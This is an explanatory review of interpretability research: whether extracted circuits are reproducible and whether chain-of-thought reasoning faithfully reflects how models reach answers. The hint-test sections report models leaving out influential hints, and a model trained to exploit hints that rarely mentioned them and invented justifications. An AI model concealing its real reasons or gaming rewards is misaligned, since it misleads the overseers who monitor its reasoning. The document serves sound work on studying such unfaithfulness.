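$N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that give statement $c$. If six of ten analyses gave one statement and four gave another, $F$ would be $1 - \left(\frac{6}{10}\cdot\frac{5}{9} + \frac{4}{10}\cdot\frac{3}{9}\right)$, or 53%. Mahale found an $F$ of 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that providers should file a statement only if a set share of reasonable analyses agree on it. The lowest share Mahale considered was 80%.

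Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement. Of the analysts' choices, the performance measure had the most influence, but the flip rate was still 59.4% when every analyst had to use the same one.

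The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m. The translation into statements is also Mahale's own. The Act does not require circuits, and a provider could describe a system's general logic without naming any layers. The result therefore matters for providers who want to use circuits as evidence.

### Why the two studies reach opposite conclusions

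Mahale also compared which sentences the circuits got right, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance given each circuit's accuracy. Kappa was 0.015, so the circuits agreed barely more than chance would predict, and Mahale rejects the idea that they are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that their own circuits were interchangeable, but the two studies controlled for different things.

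| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of inputs | Search method, ablation, performance measure, threshold, prompts and sample |
| What stayed fixed | The task, and the search settings for each model | The model and the task |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88 to 96% on average, without the smallest model | 51 to 95%, depending on size |
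| How they compared circuits | Transfer to other inputs | Agreement on individual sentences, and the resulting statement |

Accuracy matters most for interpreting kappa, because two circuits that cannot do the task will agree only by luck, and their low kappa is not evidence of two working mechanisms. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, the smallest size, and circuits of that size were right 51% of the time, which is about chance for a choice between two names. The large circuits are better evidence because their accuracy reached 95% and their kappa was still below 0.05.

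Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples in the four larger models, but this figure is not corrected for chance. Circuits that are right 88 to 96% of the time would agree on about 79 to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The two studies may therefore have found much the same thing on this measure. The case for a single mechanism then depends on the transfer and interchange tests, which Mahale did not run.

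Both main findings can be true. A model may copy rare and common words with the same mechanism, while analysts using different settings extract different parts of it and make different mistakes. In that case, a difference between two circuits is weak evidence that the model has two mechanisms, and a single circuit is a poor basis for an official statement about where the mechanism is.

### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

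Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after the researchers removed 18 neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much of such a group is needed, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

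The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a run on the first step alone, which in the example asks for the main character. For most questions, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

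These subsets need not be rival mechanisms, because the effects of individual neurons roughly added up. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and each of the 12 neurons can lower the lead by 0.6. Any six neurons are then enough to change the answer, so the group can be split into two halves that each do so. If the lead is 6 points, changing the answer takes 11 neurons, so there can't be two separate subsets that each do it. Consistent with this, Yavuz found separate subsets for 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data.

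In another experiment, a group of 12 neurons passed the usual checks without carrying the information it seemed to carry. Setting these neurons to zero reduced a model's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The comparison with random neurons could not have revealed that the 12 neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed. Yavuz found no sign that this signal contained anything about the particular city.

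### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it might not matter that two incompatible explanations both pass. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Likewise, people who want to predict or control a model could use any explanation that lets them do so, but they would have to stop claiming to have found the actual mechanism. That is a serious loss on the view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which defines the field by explanations that refer to real entities and causal processes, as opposed to useful rules of thumb. Explanations that agree on every tested input may also disagree on new ones, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of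 explanations that fit instead of picking one.

Combining several criteria can reduce the number of explanations that pass. The interchange test does this in the invented exclusive-or network. Requiring completeness can also merge two conflicting explanations into one, as in the earlier network with two identical parts, where the correct explanation names both. When many explanations fit because the permitted ones are too flexible, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting them, for example by limiting their complexity. When the network really does have several sufficient mechanisms, it recommends more targeted interventions. Supporters of combining criteria concede that no single current criterion is enough, and they cannot promise that a combination will be. In a symmetrical network, for instance, two explanations may be mirror images of each other and equally simple,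 so a general preference for simplicity cannot choose between them.

Researchers can also require explanations to be robust. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el", and a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the data equally well, but only the first implies that the model infers gender from the profession. Sentences about men with other jobs would distinguish the two explanations. But the original data cannot settle the question, so researchers still have to think of inputs that would.

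Requiring reproducibility also has a drawback, because many published circuits might fail. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the measured effect of a component varies considerably between inputs, and that methods for finding circuits amplify this variation. They want researchers to report stability routinely. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running at least three extractions and keeping the connections that appear in most of them.

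Stable results can still be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of a task in five language models. But ablating one task's circuit reduced performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the circuit's own task, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied from example to example.

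## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought helped to produce the answer (its causal faithfulness) by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes, much as they do with circuits. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four such tests, and many later papers extend them or respond to their weaknesses.

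### Four ways to alter the reasoning

In one question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of all Huhulians own at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose the right option, 7.2%.

| Test | What the researchers do | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off after one of its sentences and ask for the answer | If the answer is already 7.2%, the model did not need the rest |
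| Adding mistakes | Change "24%" to "20%" in one sentence and let the model continue from there | If the answer is still 7.2%, the model may be ignoring its own text |
| Paraphrasing | Have a language model reword the beginning, then let the original model continue | If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried hidden information |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | If accuracy is higher than with no reasoning, the extra processing helps whatever the text says |

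After the change to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the text.

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Replacing the written reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over answering with no reasoning, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from its content rather than from extra processing or signals hidden in the wording.

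Results from the other two tests varied widely between question sets. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the possible positions of the cut or the mistake.

| Question set | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
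| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

A model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it. On the logic questions, the reasoning often determined the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag it made the answers less accurate.

### Larger models and harder questions

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a quicker measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models depended less on the chain of thought, and all the models depended less on it when the sums were easier. This is probably because a more capable model can often find the answer without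 it.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models and reproduced part of the pattern. Larger Llama 2 models again depended less on their reasoning. In the Pythia family, the smallest models also seemed to ignore their text, but mostly because they favoured certain answer letters. A model that always answers A gives the same answer with and without reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the measure by how often the model picks the same letter after the options have changed places:

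$$U = \frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without reasoning}}{\text{share of letters that are the same after shuffling the options}}$$

Suppose a weak model nearly always answers A, so both shares are 80%. Its corrected score is 1. A capable model might give the same answer 90% of the time but the same letter only 30% of the time, because it still picks the right answer when that answer moves to a new position. Its corrected score is 3.

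Across models and question sets, the corrected score tracked accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that is explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.) Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the corrected score measures faithfulness. Part of the relationship is built into the formula, because answering correctly raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. The objection also applies to the uncorrected score, since an accurate model may give the same answer twice simply because that answer is correct.

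Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied difficulty more directly with a version of the mistake test. They took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets.

| Question set | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
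|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, the text mattered more on questions that were harder for them. The kind of edit does not seem to explain all of this difference. Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the school maths and inserted false claims in the other two sets, but when they inserted false claims into the school maths, Gemma still followed only 6.5% of them. In hard arithmetic problems the kind of edit did matter, as Gemma followed 64.5% of altered numbers but only 18.6% of false claims. The cleanest evidence comes from MMLU, where the format and the kinds of edit were the same for every subject. The share of edits followed there ranged from 7.5% in high-school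 psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

Automatic scoring exaggerated the gap between the question sets because it marked some correct answers to the puzzles as wrong. In a random sample that two people labelled, Gemma followed the altered step in 0% of cases on school maths, 15% on exam questions and 24% on puzzles, the same order as under automatic scoring.

DeepSeek's model, which was specially trained to reason, followed few of the altered steps and does not fit the pattern neatly. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work. They altered only the steps it wrote after its main thinking section, so the result is not evidence about that section.

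### When the answer stays the same

A model's written solution to 17 × 6 adds 60 and 42 to get 102. If a researcher changes "7 × 6 = 42" to "7 × 6 = 44" and the model still answers 102, the original reasoning may have been unfaithful, but there are several other possible explanations.

The model may have used the written 42 in the normal run and an internal calculation in the altered run. Backup name mover heads cause the same problem for circuits.

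The text may also be redundant. If a researcher deletes "7 × 6 = 42" but leaves "60 + 42 = 102", the model can still get the answer from the remaining line. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how removing a step changes the probability of every later step as well as the answer. This method could show that "60 + 42 = 102" depended on the deleted line. It works less well when two steps repeat the same fact, because removing either one changes little. An extended version also removes pairs of steps, but it still fits a model in which the effects of individual steps are added together.

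The model may also have corrected the mistake. If it continues "wait, 7 × 6 is 42", the altered step affected what it wrote next, so the unchanged answer doesn't show that it ignores its text. Jia and Mu count such self-corrections separately from "silent" cases, in which the model carries on without mentioning the mistake. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. They used an LLM judge (a language model that classifies text) to sort 15,336 continuations that had not followed the mistake, and the share classified as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the judge's instructions. The number of continuations that followed the mistake did not depend on these instructions, so it is the more reliable result.

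Edited reasoning can also be unlike anything the model would write. One of Jia and Mu's insertions states that the answer is "clearly" a certain wrong option, and a model may dismiss such a sentence even if it relies on its own reasoning. If the model instead adopts the wrong option, the sentence has influenced it, but this does not show that the deleted reasoning produced the original answer. Jia and Mu checked one aspect of this problem by introducing numerical errors of different sizes, and the rate at which Gemma followed them varied by at most 4 percentage points. They did not use errors that the model had made itself.

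Finally, the written reasoning may accurately describe the model's computation without affecting the answer. A model might internally multiply 10 and 7 each by 6, add the results, and write down exactly those steps. Its text would have explanatory faithfulness even if editing it never changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, but they consider it less trustworthy because it need not match the earlier computation.

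If the answer stays the same after the written reasoning is edited, this supports only the conclusion that the model could reach the answer despite that edit. If the model also gives the same answer with no written reasoning, the reasoning was not necessary. Neither result shows that the written reasoning describes the model's computation incorrectly.

### Measuring lost confidence

An edit can also make a model less sure of its answer without changing it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with normalised logit difference decay (NLDD):

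$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}}}{S}, \qquad \mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\lvert \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} \rvert}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{right}}$ is the model's score for the right answer, $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ is its highest score for anything else, and $S$ is the typical spread of its scores. If the edit reduces the right answer's lead from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If the lead grows from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50. Dividing by the original lead makes different models comparable, since $S$ cancels out of the second formula.

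Ye and colleagues corrupted one reasoning step at a time and deleted the steps after it. On school maths, NLDD was about 96 for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, DeepSeek scored 84.3 and Llama 20.6. Gemma scored −52.5, although it answered 99% of the puzzles correctly. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already worked out the answers and that its written reasoning interfered. But Gemma may have become more confident because the later steps were deleted.

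Ye and colleagues also define a reasoning horizon, the step at which corruption does the most damage. They report that it lies 70 to 85% of the way through the reasoning and suggest that developers could cut the text off there. Their detailed results vary more, with the horizon at step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek on school maths and at the last of 16 steps for both DeepSeek and Llama on PrOntoQA. They acknowledge that a low score late in the text is also ambiguous, because the model may not use that step or the earlier steps may already have been enough.

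### Removing a step from the weights

Deleting a sentence from the text does not delete the knowledge behind it. A model that loses the line "Canberra is the capital of Australia" can recover the fact from its parameters. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, remove it there instead:

1. The model writes a chain of thought, and the researchers split it into sentences.
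2. For each sentence, they train a fresh copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less probable. They change only one matrix in each MLP, where earlier research suggests that models store facts.
3. They ask each copy the original question and have it answer without writing any reasoning.
4. If any copy gives a different answer, they count the chain of thought as faithful.

The copies have to remain otherwise intact. On other questions from the same set, they gave the same answers as the original model 95 to 99% of the time, and their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

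On difficult school science questions, unlearning changed Llama 3 8B's answer in 40% of cases, while adding mistakes to the text changed it in 16%. Unlearning detected more faithful reasoning in most comparisons. One exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, where unlearning changed 22% of answers and adding mistakes changed 50%.

The two methods test different things. Unlearning shows that the knowledge expressed in the text contributes to the answer even when the text is absent, which is closer to explanatory faithfulness. It cannot show that the text produced the answer, because the altered copy answers without a chain of thought. Tutek and colleagues include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' quick measure treats each of these as a sign that the model did not need its text,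 yet Tutek and colleagues find faithful reasoning in up to 71% of them by unlearning. These results are compatible because the model can answer without the text and still use the facts in it.

Tutek and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound. If the answer stays the same, the unlearning may have missed the relevant knowledge, the model may have had another valid line of reasoning, or the explanation may have been unfaithful. A changed answer doesn't always show that the explanation was faithful, because the last sentence of a chain of thought often states the answer. Making that sentence's words less probable may suppress the answer directly, whatever reasoning led to it.

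The weight-based and text-based tests can also rank models differently. Zaman and Srivastava applied the unlearning and filler tests to reasoning that left out an influential hint. At least half of the testable reasoning from Llama 3.2 3B passed the unlearning test. Gemma 3 4B did worse on the unlearning test and better on the filler test, so its answers seemed to depend more on the text and less on the knowledge behind individual steps.

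### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from the idea that a prompt can influence an answer directly or through the reasoning. They count reasoning as faithful only if it has the three properties in the table, where $P$ is the prompt, $C$ is the chain of thought and $A$ is the answer.

| Property | Requirement | Measure | Better |
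|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The reasoning determines the answer | $H_q(A \mid C)$ | Lower |
| Completeness | The prompt adds nothing once the reasoning is known | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(A \mid P, C) \parallel p(A \mid C))$ | Lower |
| Necessity | The answer depends on the reasoning | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(A \mid P, C) \parallel p(A \mid P))$ | Higher |

$H_q$ is the uncertainty in a second model $q$'s prediction of the answer when $q$ is given only the reasoning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are equal. For the last two measures, the researchers stop the answer from attending to the prompt or to the reasoning.

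In the Australian example, suppose the model gives C (Melbourne) a probability of 0.9 when it has both the prompt and the reasoning. If we treat the other options as one, the necessity score is 0.04 if hiding the reasoning lowers this probability to 0.8, and 0.79 if hiding it lowers the probability to 0.3. The argument about the seat of government in 1901 could be necessary, and also sufficient because a reader would infer C from it. It would still be incomplete if the professor's hint raised the probability of C directly.

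A hint can affect the answer both directly and through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning written in response to the professor's hint, but without mentioning it, made the hinted answer more likely for every small model and question set they tested. The hint's direct effect was larger than the effect through the reasoning in some cases and smaller in others.

The completeness measure can count information as passing through the reasoning even when no reader could see it in the text. The measure blocks the answer's attention to the prompt, but the reasoning can still draw on the prompt. The activations at the words about Melbourne could therefore carry information about the professor to the answer.

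Jia and colleagues tested their measures on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. According to LLM judges, Qwen's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so the researchers expected Qwen to score better. It did on sufficiency and on two gradient-based measures, which compare how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. But DeepSeek scored better on the necessity measure in the table, because hiding the reasoning changed its answers more than Qwen's.

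Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is unreliable by itself, but the expectation may be wrong instead. Acknowledging a hint is evidence of explanatory faithfulness, while necessity concerns causal faithfulness, and Jia and colleagues describe their three properties as logically independent. Qwen could therefore report the hint honestly and still need its reasoning less. Comparing two models is also a weak test, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would put them in the expected order half the time.

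The completeness measure had a separate problem in a model trained to repair code, where it depended strongly on how certain the model was of its answer, but not in a consistent direction. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures, which changed more smoothly.

### Do the measures rise together?

If text-based and weight-based tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should also improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Their "contextual" measures alter the text of the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues' tests do, and their "parametric" measure is the share of reasoning steps whose unlearning changes the answer. In their procedure, FaithMATE, they sampled several chains of thought for each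 question and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and scored the trained model on every measure.

Contextual and parametric scores tended to rise together. Training on a contextual measure raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the parametric measure raised contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun and colleagues call the relationship asymmetric and recommend the parametric measure as the more dependable training target. The two success rates hardly differ, so the evidence for asymmetry is the size of the gains. On the logic questions, training on the filler test produced about 79% of the parametric gain that came from training on the parametric measure itself, while training on early answering produced about 23%. The gains were small. The largest average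 gain on the science questions was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Contextual measures did not always agree. Training on one of the four text-altering tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, but when Sun and colleagues trained models on the mistake test, the paraphrasing score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. The answer should change after a mistake but stay the same after a paraphrase, so a model that becomes sensitive to every alteration will do better on the mistake test and worse on the paraphrasing test.

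If two measures rise together, that is also weak evidence that they measure the same property, because training may have improved something else that affects both. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as good for health even though it wrote that spa trips might not improve health. After training, it wrote that rest is healthy and that a spa trip involves rest. The new reasoning fits the answer better, but it may not describe the computation any better. Accuracy on the science questions also rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, and the chains of thought that improved most on contextual measures were rarely the ones that improved most on the parametric measure. Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures is valid, because they had no independent record of how the models reached their answers.

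## Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A chain of thought can help produce an answer and still leave out what led to it. Researchers look for such omissions by altering the question instead of the reasoning. In a hint test, they add a cue that changes the model's answer, as the professor's hint did in the Australian example, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. This tests explanatory faithfulness only for the cue they added.

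### Six kinds of hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the right answers. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

In 2025, Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Later studies have reused its six kinds of hint.

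| Hint | What the model sees when the hinted answer is A |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor or the user favours A |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, apparently the model's own, that already chose A |
| Visual pattern | Solved examples in which a black square marks the chosen option, and the same mark beside A |
| Metadata | Tags around the question that list A as the answer |
| Grader hacking | Code for a marking function that accepts only A |
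| Unethical information | A notice that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer, which is A |

The score is how often the reasoning mentions the hint when a model switches to the hinted option. If a hint causes 40 such switches across 200 questions and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%. The other 160 questions do not count.

Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, averaged across the types of hint. For the group of hints that includes unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

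Anthropic also tried to raise the rate by training Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would reveal more in it. The rate at first rose by 63% of its starting value on one question set and 41% on another, but it levelled off at 28% on the first and 20% on the second. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time in most test settings. It often invented an argument for the wrong answer.

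Some switches may have nothing to do with the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports having Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer 198 difficult science questions twice without a hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, a hint test could have counted these 16 switches as silent use of the hint. Anthropic's study corrected for random switching by assuming that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any option. That correction is too small if the model has already ruled some out.

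Hints that point to wrong answers largely avoid this problem, but models may treat them differently from hints that point to right answers. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An average over right and wrong hints therefore depends on the proportion of each.

### Admitting to a hint when asked

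A larger study, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, covers 9,154 trials with 11 models. In the main experiment, models with no special instructions mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 25% and 39%, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one of them, a tag gave the wrong meaning of "GDP", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right one without commenting on the tag. That counts as a failure to mention the hint, although nothing is missing from the explanation of the answer. Across all the conditions of the main experiment, models chose the hinted option 1,281 times and mentioned the hint in 899 of those cases (70%), but in about a third of the trials the instructions had told them to report any hints.

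After each answer, the experimenter asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of the trials without special instructions, the model said it had seen the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* interprets this as deliberate omission, but the evidence is weak. The hint was still in the conversation, so the model could have found it when asked, even if it had not noticed it earlier. Asking about hints also suggests that there was one. In a related check, models instructed to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

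In a separate comparison, that instruction raised the mention rate from 51.4% to 86.4%, but it also lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of trials in which models chose the hinted wrong answer from 29.5% to 53.2%. Telling models only that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference in the main experiment.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

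Planted hints are artificial, as Anthropic acknowledges. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unmentioned influences in ordinary questions. The researchers gave 15 models pairs of questions of the form "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one correct answer is yes and the other is no.

One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the published example, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.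 Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but the two are inconsistent.

Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
3. The right answer to the version it did worse on went against that lean.

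Of the 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini met the conditions on 13.49%, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking met them on two pairs, or 0.04%.

The last figure is consistent with the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out three quarters of the hints that changed its answer. A hint test counts only cases where the model was influenced, while this test counts all pairs, including the many on which a model shows no bias. Claude may rarely be influenced by the order of two names and still fail to mention an influence when there is one.

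The cause is also less certain here, because the researchers did not add it. Changing the order of the names might lead a model to recall different facts, so each argument could fairly describe how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, the facts change systematically, as when a model cites different release dates for the same film and so gives the same answer to both questions. Second, the researchers could partly predict the bias from the model's activations before the reasoning began, though this does not show that the model used that information. They call their evidence preliminary and treat consistency across a pair as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

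Some models made another kind of omission on hard maths problems. They reached a correct conclusion through an illogical step but presented the conclusion as proved. In separate runs, the same models classified these steps as illogical.

### Three classifiers for the same reasoning

All hint tests need a way to decide whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this decision matters, using runs from *Lie to Me*. That study had given 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with and without hints. Young took the 10,276 cases in which one of five kinds of hint had changed the answer to the hinted option, and applied three classifiers to all of them:

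- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". Any match counts as an acknowledgement.
- The same patterns, followed by a panel of three language models that votes on the cases with no match. The panel can only add acknowledgements, so this rate is never lower than the first.
- Claude Sonnet 4 as an LLM judge, with the task of deciding whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

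The table gives the share of cases that each classifier counted as faithful.

| Model | Patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

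The choice of classifier changes the ranking as well as the rates. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the panel method but seventh when Claude is the classifier, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Seed-1.6-Flash is last under every method.

Most of the disagreement concerns two kinds of hint. (Young's pattern-only rates for the separate kinds of hint average about 82%, which does not match the overall 74.4%, so the comparison below leaves them out.)

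| Hint | Cases | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Accepted only by panel method | Accepted only by Claude | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader hacking | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

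For sycophancy hints, the two methods gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases. Given how often each method accepts a case, unrelated verdicts would agree 53.7% of the time, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537), or 0.06, which is close to chance. Kappa is low because the panel method accepts nearly everything. The verdicts are still related, since the panel method accepted all but two of the 1,097 cases that Claude accepted. Claude appears to apply the panel method's standard plus a further requirement.

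Young further requires the text to present the answer as depending on the hint, not just mention the hint. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also chose B. A pattern matches because the text mentions the hint, but Claude rejects the case because the text gives the analysis, not the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer. The same split occurs with consistency hints when a model notes its earlier answer, writes that it will look at the problem afresh, and chooses that answer again.

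Young considers both readings defensible and argues that they measure different things. But dependence is the better standard for explaining why the answer switched. The data include only cases where the model answered differently without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The mention still has some value because it alerts readers to the professor's opinion, but they may misunderstand how that opinion affected the answer.

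Claude's verdicts don't reliably show whether the model depended on the hint either. On metadata hints, Claude accepted a response that said D seemed "most consistent with the expected format", which it took as an indirect reference to the tags. Few readers would learn from that phrase that the prompt contained the answer. Young had no human labels to check any of the three classifiers against. All three read only the text, so none can detect what the model relied on.

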